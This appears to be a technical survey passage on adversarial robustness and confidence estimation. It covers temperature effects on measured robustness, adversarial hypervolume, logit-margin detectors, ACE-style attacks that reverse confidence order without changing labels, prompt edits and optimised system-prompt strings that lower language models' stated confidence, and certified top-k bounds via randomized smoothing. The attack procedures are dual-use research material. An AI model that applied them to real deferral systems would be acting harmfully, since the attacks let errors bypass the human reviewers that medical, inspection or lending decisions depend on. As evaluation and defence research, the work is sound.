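The gap between clean and attacked confidence falls from 11 percentage points to 0.03 in the overconfident version and to almost zero in the underconfident one. These figures measure confidence in whichever class ranks first, so they don't show how far confidence in the true class drops. Each attack was also run separately on each version, so the adversarial texts can differ between versions.

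Measured accuracy rises only because the attacks fail to find texts that would fool the model. All three versions rank the classes identically on any given text, so a text that fools the original also fools the other two. The attacks choose each edit by how it changes the model's probabilities, and at extreme temperatures these changes are too small to guide the search. Raina and colleagues found that calibrating the model before the attack removed much of the apparent robustness, and that letting the attacker optimise the temperature removed practically all of it.

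This kind of overconfidence can also arise by accident. When the team normalised gradients during otherwise ordinary training, mean clean confidence rose to 99.96% and accuracy under PWWS rose to 53.03%. They urge researchers to include temperature scaling in all robustness evaluations. An extreme logit scale can produce both a small confidence drop and a high robust accuracy, so the two are not independent evidence of robustness.

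Before comparing confidence drops between models, an evaluator can calibrate each model on clean held-out data to put their confidence scores on a comparable scale. Another option is to divide the attacked logit margin by the clean one. This ratio is 1/6 at every temperature in the three-class example. However, the ratio becomes unstable when the clean margin is close to zero.

### Adversarial hypervolume

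A confidence drop measures the loss at a single perturbation budget. Two models can lose the same amount of confidence at 8/255 even if one fails at 1/255 and the other not until 7/255. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proposes adversarial hypervolume, which tracks worst-case confidence as the budget grows from zero to its full value.

They first rescale the true class's probability. With C classes, the normalised confidence is

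$$c(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{\ln p_y(x)}{\ln C}\right)$$

This is 1 when the true class has all the probability and 0 when it has 1/C or less. For each perturbation size z, they take the lowest value that an attack can reach, and then average over sizes up to the budget ε:

$$F(z) = \min_{\|\delta\| = z} c(x+\delta), \qquad \text{AH} = \int_0^1 F(t\varepsilon)\,dt \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\!\left(\frac{i\varepsilon}{N}\right)$$

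The experiments use N = 10 equal steps and average the result over test images. The term "hypervolume" comes from multi-objective optimisation, where it measures the region under a curve of best trade-offs. Here the trade-off is between a small perturbation and low confidence.

With five classes, normalised confidence is 0.86 for the clean stop sign, 0.46 for A, 0 for B and 0.37 for C. A scores higher than C although the model mislabels A. The model always errs when the true-class probability is below 1/C, but it can also err when the probability is higher. Guo, Gong and colleagues also compute a version that replaces c with the probability margin and sets negative values to 0. This gives 0.70 for the clean image, 0 for A and B, and 0.02 for C.

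Suppose a confident model has worst-case margins of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 on an image at four increasing budgets, while a cautious model has margins of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15. Their hypervolumes are 0.55 and 0.225, so the confident model looks much better, although only the cautious model still gives the right label at the full budget.

Guo, Gong and colleagues found similar mismatches among real defences on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255 and labels each defence with the year of the paper that introduced it.

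| Network and defence | Robust accuracy | Hypervolume, normalised confidence | Hypervolume, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, none | 1.65% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, 2018 | 19.24% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2022 | 60.27% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 70.97% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021, with more data | 71.84% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | 72.35% | 0.70 | 0.43 |

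The 2023 defence has the highest robust accuracy, 12 points above the 2022 defence, but a lower hypervolume in both versions. Guo, Gong and colleagues suggest that some strong models are less confident on difficult images, or more cautious in general, and that this caution may even be a sign of robustness. If so, a higher hypervolume does not always mean that a model is more robust.

The scale of the logits may explain part of the mismatch. On images a model still classifies correctly, a lower temperature raises the probability margin without moving any decision boundary. As the temperature approaches zero, the margin version becomes robust accuracy averaged over the ten budgets. Comparing the models at matched temperatures would show how much of the difference comes from confidence alone.

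Hypervolume separates some models with similar robust accuracy. Additional training data raised the WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy only from 70.97% to 71.84%, but increased its hypervolume from 0.71 to 0.75. The extra data may have helped at smaller budgets, raised confidence on images the model already got right, or both.

Guo, Gong and colleagues also present the measure as a way to detect small gains from weak defences, but their figures for the undefended network conflict. In the main comparison, the network's hypervolume is 0.2127 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.0912 for ℓ∞ attacks. In the test of weak defences, these values are 0.0009 and 0.0000, although the network's accuracy under attack is nearly the same. Spatial smoothing, which blurs the image before classification, scores 0.2033 against ℓ2 attacks, a large gain over 0.0009 but a slight loss compared with 0.2127. The margin results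 repeat 0.2127 and 0.0912 to the last digit, which is implausible for a different confidence measure.

Like measured robust accuracy, measured hypervolume is an upper bound on the true value. The tests used two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack and omitted Square. These attacks left the undefended network with 1.65% accuracy, whereas RobustBench lists 0.0% robust accuracy for a standard network with the same clean accuracy. The measure also doesn't separate clean performance from performance under attack, as its creators acknowledge. A model that misclassifies clean images, or classifies them with low confidence, has a low curve from the start.

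### Confidence drop in network intrusion detection

Confidence drops and success rates can lead to opposite conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), a draft circulated for feedback, studies neural networks that classify network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. It evaluates about 2,200 configurations, varying the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of input features from 12 to 123, and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. The attacks are FGSM, BIM and PGD.

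Success rates rose with depth, while confidence drops shrank:

| Network | Confidence drop, across conditions | Reported success rates at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Large median, wide spread (one hidden layer) | Below 0.3 (one hidden layer, ReLU, 30 features, no defence) |
| Deep | Minimal, narrow spread (five hidden layers) | Above 0.5 and 0.6 (four and five hidden layers, ReLU, all features, adversarial training) |
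| Deep, other activations | – | Near 1.0 (four and five hidden layers, ELU or Tanh, all features, adversarial training) |

The two columns come from different sets of runs. The drops cover many conditions, while the success rates come from a comparison in which the deep networks also had more input features. The numerical features are standardised, so ε = 0.5 allows each to change by up to half a standard deviation.

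elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that attacks on shallow networks make them uncertain without changing the label, while attacks on deep networks lead to confident mistakes. The finding for shallow networks fits the definition of confidence drop. Like output C, a prediction can survive after the true class has lost much of its probability. Such a prediction may be close to the decision boundary, where a stronger attack could flip it.

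The result for deep networks is harder to reconcile with the paper's definition of a confidence drop as the fall in the correct class's probability, because a network can't combine minimal drops with confident mistakes on the same inputs. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on clean traffic. If an attack changes the label, that probability must fall to 0.5 or less, so the drop is at least 0.49. If the network is confident in the wrong label, the drop is close to 1.

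The plotted drops may describe mostly failed attacks. If only a few attacks succeeded in most conditions, the median drop could be minimal even though every successful attack caused a large one. The narrow spread would then show stability on most inputs. Or the plotted drops may be in the highest probability instead of the correct class's. Output B has a confidence drop of 0.79, but its highest probability rises by 0.10. A minimal drop in the highest probability, combined with a high success rate, would indeed indicate confident mistakes. Reporting the drop separately for successful and failed attacks would settle the question.

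The attacks' low success rate against the shallow network is also uncertain evidence of robustness. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and has a zero gradient there, which can prevent an attack from finding useful directions. All three attacks rely on gradients, so they may have missed perturbations that a gradient-free search would find. The same problem made the text classifiers appear more robust than they were. But elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately gave the attacker full access to the network and free control over its input features. They consider both unrealistic in practice, so a real intruder may do worse than these attacks.

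### Margins for single predictions

An operator may want to know which individual predictions an attacker could change. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these predictions can be identified from the logit margin on the unaltered image, without running an attack. The paper defines the logit margin as the gap between the two highest logits, so it is never negative and can be computed without the correct label. It compares this with the input margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

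They call a model margin-consistent if the two margins put all images in the same order:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

Here d_in is the input margin and d_out is the logit margin. They prove that the logit margin works as a perfect detector if and only if this property holds. If it holds, then for every budget some cut-off on the logit margin separates the images an attacker can flip from those it can't. If two images are in the wrong order, no cut-off works for a budget between their input margins.

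Ngnawé and colleagues tested robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated the input margins of 10,000 test images per model by running the FAB attack without a limit on perturbation size. In most models, the input margin had a strong rank correlation with the logit margin, up to 0.86, and the logit margin detected vulnerable images well at 8/255. Two CIFAR-10 models had much weaker correlations, and the detector raised many false alarms on them. A reported logit margin is therefore informative only after this correlation has been checked for that model.

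Logit margins aren't comparable between models, even when the models are perfectly margin-consistent. Doubling all of a model's logits doubles every logit margin but doesn't change the input margins or the order of the images, so a logit-margin cut-off chosen for one network has no particular meaning for another.

The method also assumes that nobody has altered the image yet. The two highest logits in output B differ by 3.11, compared with 2.08 for the clean photograph, so the detector would rate the attacked image as safer. *Volatility in Certainty (VC)* (2025) has the same problem. It measures the dispersion of a model's sorted probabilities, also without using the true label. In tests with FGSM, the logarithm of this measure had a correlation below −0.90 with accuracy in most cases, which suggests that it can warn of falling performance. But sorting removes the class names, so the measure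 would not change if an attack swapped the probabilities of stop sign and billboard on the clean photograph.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, propose a score based on the two highest probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

The score is 0.875 for the clean stop sign, 0.07 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.06 for C. It equals 1 − e^(−d_out), so within one model it ranks predictions exactly as the logit margin does. Lassance and De Bock distinguish it from adversarial robustness. It measures how wrong the model's learned probability distribution could be before the prediction changed, without considering changes to the input. B's high score is consistent with that definition, but it shows that a high score doesn't mean a prediction is protected against an attacker.

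When the lowest-scoring predictions on tabular datasets were discarded first, accuracy on the remainder rose more consistently with this score than with an existing one based on generative forests, a relative of random forests.

Lassance and De Bock warn that their score may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first. Within a single model, changing the temperature alters the scores but not their order, so it doesn't affect which predictions to discard first. The warning matters more when scores are compared across models, as in their main application, which uses the score to choose a classifier for each input. An overconfident classifier could then be chosen simply because its logits are larger.

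## Attacks that alter confidence and leave the label unchanged

An attacker can change a model's confidence in its predictions without changing any predicted label, as in output C. This harms systems that use confidence to decide whether to act on a prediction. The amount of harm depends on whether the attack lowers all confidences together or changes which predictions are the most confident.

### Selective prediction

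In selective prediction, a system accepts the predictions in which the model is most confident and rejects the others, often by passing them to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of errors among them. With g(x) equal to 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[C(x_i) \neq y_i]}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

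Suppose a road-sign classifier labels ten photographs, eight of them correctly. Its confidence in the correct labels is 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.72, and its confidence in the two wrong labels is 0.55 and 0.45. If the system rejects the two predictions with the lowest confidence, the eight it keeps are all correct.

The next two attacks change confidences but no labels. The first halves every confidence. The two wrong predictions still have the lowest confidence, so rejecting the two least confident predictions still leaves 8 of 8 correct. The second attack reverses the confidence ranking, so the prediction that had confidence 0.98 now has 0.45, the one that had 0.95 now has 0.55, and so on. The two wrong predictions now have 0.98 and 0.95, so the system keeps them and rejects two correct ones, which leaves 6 of 8 correct.

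A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the system accepts more and more predictions. The area under it, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. If $r_n$ is the share of errors among the n most confident predictions, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n$$

For the ten clean photographs, $r_n$ is 0 up to n = 8, then 1/9 and 2/10, so the AURC is 0.03. After the reversal, $r_n$ starts at 1 and falls to 2/10, so the AURC is 0.49.

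AURC also depends on the model's overall error rate e. A random order gives an AURC of about e. If the errors have the highest confidences, selective risk is 1 up to coverage e and e/c at any higher coverage c, so the area is e + e ln(1/e). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this dependence because it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random order gives an AUROC of 0.5. For the ten photographs, AUROC falls from 1 to 0 when the order reverses.

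### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.80 are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin b by its number of predictions $n_b$:

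$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

With two bins split at 0.70, the eight clean predictions in the upper bin have a mean confidence of 0.875 and are all correct. The two in the lower bin have a mean confidence of 0.50 and are both wrong. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.20. After the reversal, accuracy is 75% in the upper bin and 100% in the lower one, so the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence are the same size and the ECE is still 0.20. If every prediction had its own bin, the reversal would raise the ECE from 0.20 to 0.39.

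The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\,(p_{ij} - o_{ij})^2$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is 1 if j is the true class of image i and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The stop-sign photograph scores 0.05 when clean, 0.55 for output A, 1.79 for B and 0.56 for C. C scores slightly worse than A, as it does under cross-entropy. For the ten photographs, the table uses a simpler version that compares only the top label's confidence with 1 or 0.

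| | Before | All halved | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Brier score, top label | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| AURC | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct after rejecting the two least confident | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Correct among those above 0.70 | 8 of 8 | none accepted | 6 of 8 |

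The Brier score is nearly the same for the two attacks, although only the reversal makes confidence useless for distinguishing correct labels from errors. Under a fixed threshold of 0.70, halving sends all ten photographs to a person, which creates more work but lets no errors through. The reversal keeps the number of referrals at two but lets both errors through.

An operator can undo a uniform fall in confidence by rescaling the scores, but if an attack reverses their order, no order-preserving rescaling can repair it. Fitting the scale can also be difficult. Raina and colleagues found that ordinary temperature calibration worked much better on overconfident models than on underconfident ones, perhaps because the right temperature for an underconfident model lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

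### ACE

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that aims for the reversed order. They call it ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It works on one image at a time:

1. Compute how the probability of the predicted label responds to a small change in each pixel.
2. If the label is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers this probability. If the label is wrong, move every pixel value in the direction that raises it.
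3. Run the model on the changed image, and keep the change if the label is still the same.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no size works, keep the original image.

ACE can use very small budgets because it doesn't have to push an image across a decision boundary. The white-box tests used ε = 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005 on pixel values between 0 and 1, compared with the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. The table shows the AURC on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for the two larger budgets. Accuracy was identical in every condition. The last two columns can be calculated from each network's error rate.

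| Network | Accuracy | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random order | All errors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.282 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 0.067 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.229 | 0.566 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 0.081 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.617 |

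At ε = 0.0005, ranking predictions by confidence was already worse than ranking them at random on all five networks. At 0.005, the damage to EfficientNetB0's ranking was close to the maximum possible. Almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong, and its Brier score rose from 0.32 to 0.82.

At the smallest budgets, the attacker would have to alter the numbers just before they enter the network, which requires unusual access. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one step.

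Galil and El-Yaniv also tested a black-box version, which computes gradients on ten substitute ResNet50 networks and queries the target only for its labels. At ε = 0.005, it raised the AURC to 0.437 on another ResNet50 but only to 0.185–0.237 on the other four networks, so a matching architecture accounted for much of its strength. Raising ε to 0.05 increased the AURC on every network. For VGG16, however, selective risk at coverages above 0.6 was higher with the smaller ε. The larger ε allows every change that the smaller one does, so the single large step must have overshot. Evaluators who want the worst-case selective risk should therefore try several step sizes.

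More elaborate confidence estimates were somewhat more robust but still failed. An ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks, which averages their probabilities, had an AURC of 0.134 at ε = 0.0005, half that of a single network, but 0.511 at ε = 0.005. SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. With a VGG16 backbone on CIFAR-10, its selective risk rose from 0.67% to 8.29% under attack. Its error rate over all images was 6.46%, so it would have had a lower error rate if it had accepted every image.

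ACE needs each image's correct label to determine whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's predictions instead, or might not need correct labels. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every "approve" decision and lower it in every "reject" decision.

### Stated confidence in language models

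Language models can also state their confidence in the text of an answer, such as "80%". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* describes attacks that search for the edits to a question or prompt that lower this number most. The edits are meant to preserve the meaning, and include synonyms, typos, and swapped or deleted words. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 questions from each of three question-answering datasets.

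The share of questions on which the attacks lowered stated confidence ranged from under 5% to 85%, depending on the setting. Successful attacks lowered it by about 20 percentage points on average. Random word edits also lowered the confidence of the larger GPT-4o on 37.9% of questions, by 11.1 points on average.

The answer often changed as well, but confidence can fall without a change of answer. In one test, Llama-3-8B answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and gave a confidence for each reasoning step. The synonym attack lowered its confidence on 130 of the 200 questions (65%). The reported rates of answer change, 22.2% among initially correct answers and 64.3% among wrong ones, are consistent with 144 correct and 56 wrong answers, which would mean 68 changed answers. The model therefore kept its answer but stated a lower confidence on at least 62 questions.

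These attacks only lower confidence, on both right and wrong answers. A system that passes low-confidence answers to a person would mainly pass on more answers. An equal fall on every question would also preserve the order of answers by confidence, so we can't tell from the falls alone whether stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

Attacks that lower accuracy but barely change confidence may matter more in practice. On movie-review sentences from AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial texts built to cause wrong answers, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* counts this as robustness, but it is a failure for people who rely on the stated confidence, because they get little warning that the model is making more mistakes.

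An attacker can also append one optimised string of words to the system prompt, where it affects every later question. On average across the datasets and prompting methods, such strings lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.3 points, while random words lowered it by only 0.3. Random words still changed 45% of initially correct answers, compared with 56% for the optimised strings, so most of the answer changes do not require a targeted attack.

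### Vision-language models

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) extends the idea behind ACE to models that answer questions about images. The experiments covered four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Each of the 12 model-benchmark pairs used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attack uses PGD with full access to the model and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. Intermediate images may change the model's answer, but the attack returns only an image that preserves it.

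The full answer matched character for character on 11,959 of the 12,000 questions, and the researchers excluded the other 41. They saved the attacked images as 8-bit files before checking, so these attacks don't depend on changes too small to store.

The attacks targeted seven ways of computing confidence, including the probability of the answer's tokens, small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, and a score based on how stable the answer is when those activations change. The median clean AUROC across the seven was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Under attack, the median was at most 0.09 in all 12 model-benchmark combinations, and 83 of the 84 individual AUROCs fell below 0.5. The mean AURC rose from 0.30 to 0.80. A random order would give 0.50, and a complete reversal about 0.85.

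The one exception was Molmo2-4B on POPE, at 0.520, with a confidence interval that includes chance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain it by splitting the AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which both answers are the same text. $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC on those pairs, and $A_{\text{different}}$ is the AUROC on the rest. POPE has only two possible answers, so the two answers match in about half its pairs. To disrupt the order of such a pair, the attack must be able to make the wrong answer's confidence at least as high as the correct answer's. On InternVL3.5-2B, the ranges of confidence that the attack could reach overlapped for 99.8% of these pairs, and the AUROC fell to 0.002. On Molmo2-4B, the ranges overlapped for only 36%, so some pairs stayed in the correct order.

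An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right can use the model's clean confidence as a guide, lowering the confidence of the confident answers and raising that of the others. This brought the AUROC below chance in every combination, with values between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two confidence measures tested. We would expect a weaker effect than from an attacker who knows the right answers, because reversing the clean order also corrects the pairs it had ranked wrongly. Fully reversing an order with a clean AUROC of 0.80 therefore gives 0.20, not 0.

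Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated a system that accepts or defers answers, with its threshold set on clean data to accept 10% of wrong answers. In the worst combination, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On InternVL3.5-2B with POPE, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, although accepting every answer would have given 50%. In all 12 combinations, an attack aimed at this system made it less accurate than accepting every answer, after they adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong.

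Moving the check to a second, independent model helped only while the attacker had no access to it. The second model's average AUROC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images made to attack the first model. The AUROC fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the second model's scores and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access to that model.

The attack requires gradients from the answering model and control of the exact image, and an image made for one model has little effect on another. Compressing the attacked image as a JPEG at quality 50 removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attack could move confidence. In a minority of images, the changes are visible on close inspection. When the models gave long answers, the trained classifiers still performed above chance on two of the four models, but the token probabilities failed on all four.

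### Calibration of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training might also protect confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with conventionally trained networks of the same architectures. It measured overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as 1 minus the mean confidence on correct ones.

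Conventional networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and under PGD many were more confident in their wrong predictions. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, on clean images as well as under attack. The mean ECE values on CIFAR-10 were:

| Models | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

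The conventional values are hard to interpret. A network that is right on 95% of clean images and nearly always confident would have an ECE of around 0.05 under the usual definition. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent gives more weight to the worst-calibrated confidence levels, which may explain the scale of the reported values. They warn that ECE means little when accuracy is below 50%, as it often is under attack. For example, a ten-class model that got every attacked image wrong with a confidence of 0.15 would have an ECE of only 0.15.

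A model can become less overconfident without becoming better calibrated, and Grabinski and colleagues say that the robust models were not always better calibrated on clean data. Lower overconfidence also doesn't make confidence more informative. In the ten-photograph example, halving every confidence lowers overconfidence from 0.50 to 0.25 but leaves the order unchanged. Grabinski and colleagues found that the robust models' confidence separated right from wrong predictions better than conventional models' confidence did, but about as poorly on attacks unlike those seen in training. PGD and Square are also designed to change labels, not to reverse the order of confidence.

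Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. They conclude that the training gave no significant protection, though their figures are slightly more favourable. At ε = 0.0005, the AURC was 0.145 with adversarial training and 0.292 without it. At ε = 0.005, the advantage was gone, with values of 0.570 and 0.553. They suspect that adversarial training concentrates on large changes that cross a decision boundary, and that training on ACE examples might work better.

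Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried something close to this, training their confidence classifiers to resist the attack. For Gemma-3-12B on POPE, moving from the lightest to the most protective training raised the AUROC under attack from 0.06 to 0.39 but lowered the clean AUROC from 0.87 to 0.63. None of their classifiers remained both informative and robust. They kept the underlying model fixed, so training the whole model could still work better.

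Some newer training methods change images to make the model more confident in the true class, then use its output on these "inverse" adversarial examples as a training target. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) found that these changes shift the model's attention from the object to the background. A model can thus become more confident without recognising the object any better.

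Their method, HICAT, estimates for each image whether the background helps or misleads, then subtracts some of the background's contribution from the target logits. To train the estimator, they compare the true class's probability on the full image with its probability on the background alone. The score they compute is

$$b = \frac{s^{+} - s^{-}}{s^{+} + s^{-} + \xi}$$

where $s^+$ is the amount by which the full image's probability is higher, $s^-$ is the amount by which the background's is higher, and ξ is a small constant. One of the two amounts is always zero, so b is close to +1 or −1 for most images. It therefore records which probability was higher but hardly anything about the size of the difference.

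Luo and colleagues' HICAT reached 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 1.46 points above their previous method. This is evidence that high-confidence training can improve accuracy under attack. It does not show whether the resulting confidence is more reliable, because they evaluated HICAT by robust accuracy and by the gap between training and test accuracy, neither of which measures calibration.

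### Systems that defer to a person

Confidence attacks do the most harm to systems that pass a case to a person only when the model is unsure. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives radiology triage and inspection cameras as examples of systems that must decide for each image whether to act or pass the case to a person. If an attack reverses the confidence order, the person reviews cases the model got right, and the model's mistakes go unreviewed. ACE does not affect a system that acts on every top label and ignores confidence, because the labels stay the same.

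Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of ordinary attacks. Kalita and Singh used the highest softmax probability to tell clean images from images attacked with PGD at 2/255 and got an AUROC of 0.37, so the attacked images tended to have higher confidence. Checking whether the prediction stayed the same under mild changes such as blur and rotation gave an AUROC of 0.83. An attacker who also optimised for stability could evade this check, but succeeded much less often. On clean data, the check was worse than plain confidence at finding errors and took 8 to 15 times the computation.

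Such checks probably would not catch ACE, because it moves wrong predictions away from the decision boundary, which should make them more stable, and moves correct ones closer to it. The stability score that Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked relied on changes to the model's activations rather than to the image, but it failed along with the others.

Monitoring overall accuracy doesn't reveal these attacks, because it stays the same. Galil and El-Yaniv make this point about a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. However, a lender normally learns about repayment only for the loans it grants, so it observes selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. It would eventually see more defaults, but only after it had lent the money. A hospital or factory could look for a rise in errors sooner by having a person check a random sample of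 accepted cases.

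## Proven bounds on top-k membership and confidence

Retention measured by attack is an upper bound on worst-case retention. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push the true class out of the top k, and the share of images with certificates is a lower bound. If the strongest available attack leaves the true class in the top 5 on 80% of images, and 60% of all images have certificates, worst-case retention at 5 is between 60% and 80%.

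### Randomized smoothing

It is hard to prove anything directly about a large neural network. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by building a new classifier from the network and certifying that instead:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on each noisy copy and count its top label as one vote.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

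The network is then called the base classifier, and the voting procedure is the smoothed classifier. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image overlap heavily with those of the old one. The vote shares can therefore change only by a limited amount, whatever the network does. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of a vote for the two leading classes, the winner stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

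$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. R is the certified radius.

The exact probabilities are unknown, so the evaluator must estimate them from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses a small sample to guess the winning class and a larger one to find a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on its probability. The runner-up's probability is then at most $1-\underline{p}$, which gives a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. The number of samples limits this radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower bound at a failure probability of 0.1% is about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

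### The top-k radius

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the result from the first label to the top k. Let p be a lower bound on the true class's vote probability. Take the k rivals with the highest upper bounds, and let $q_t$ be the sum of the t smallest of these bounds. The true class stays in the top k for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R, where R solves

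$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The left side is the lowest probability the attacker can give the true class. To remove that class from the top k, the attacker must raise k rival classes to at least that probability. The right side limits how far the attacker can raise them, because t rivals with a combined probability of at most Φ(·) can't all have more than 1/t of Φ(·). For k = 1, the equation reduces to the top-1 formula.

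Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a stop-sign photograph vote 50% stop sign, 20% yield, 15% speed limit, 10% no entry and 5% billboard. Treating these shares as exact, the top-1 radius is 0.25 × (0 + 0.84) = 0.21. For k = 3, the relevant rivals are yield, speed limit and no entry:

| t | Rivals in the sum | $q_t$ | Solution for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no entry | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | no entry, speed limit | 0.25 | 0.34 |
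| 3 | no entry, speed limit, yield | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The proof holds if any one value of t works, so the certified radius is the largest solution, 0.35. At that distance, the probability of "stop sign" could fall to 24%, and the combined probability of the three rivals could reach 72%, or 24% each.

A top-k certificate can also exist when the smoothed classifier's top label is wrong. If yield had 50% of the votes and the correct label, stop sign, had 20%, stop sign would have no top-1 certificate but would still be guaranteed to stay in the top 3 up to a radius of 0.11.

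Jia, Cao and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified without further assumptions about the base classifier. For any larger perturbation, there is some base classifier with the same vote probabilities for which the true class would fall out of the top k. The actual network may be more robust than this worst case, so an image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable.

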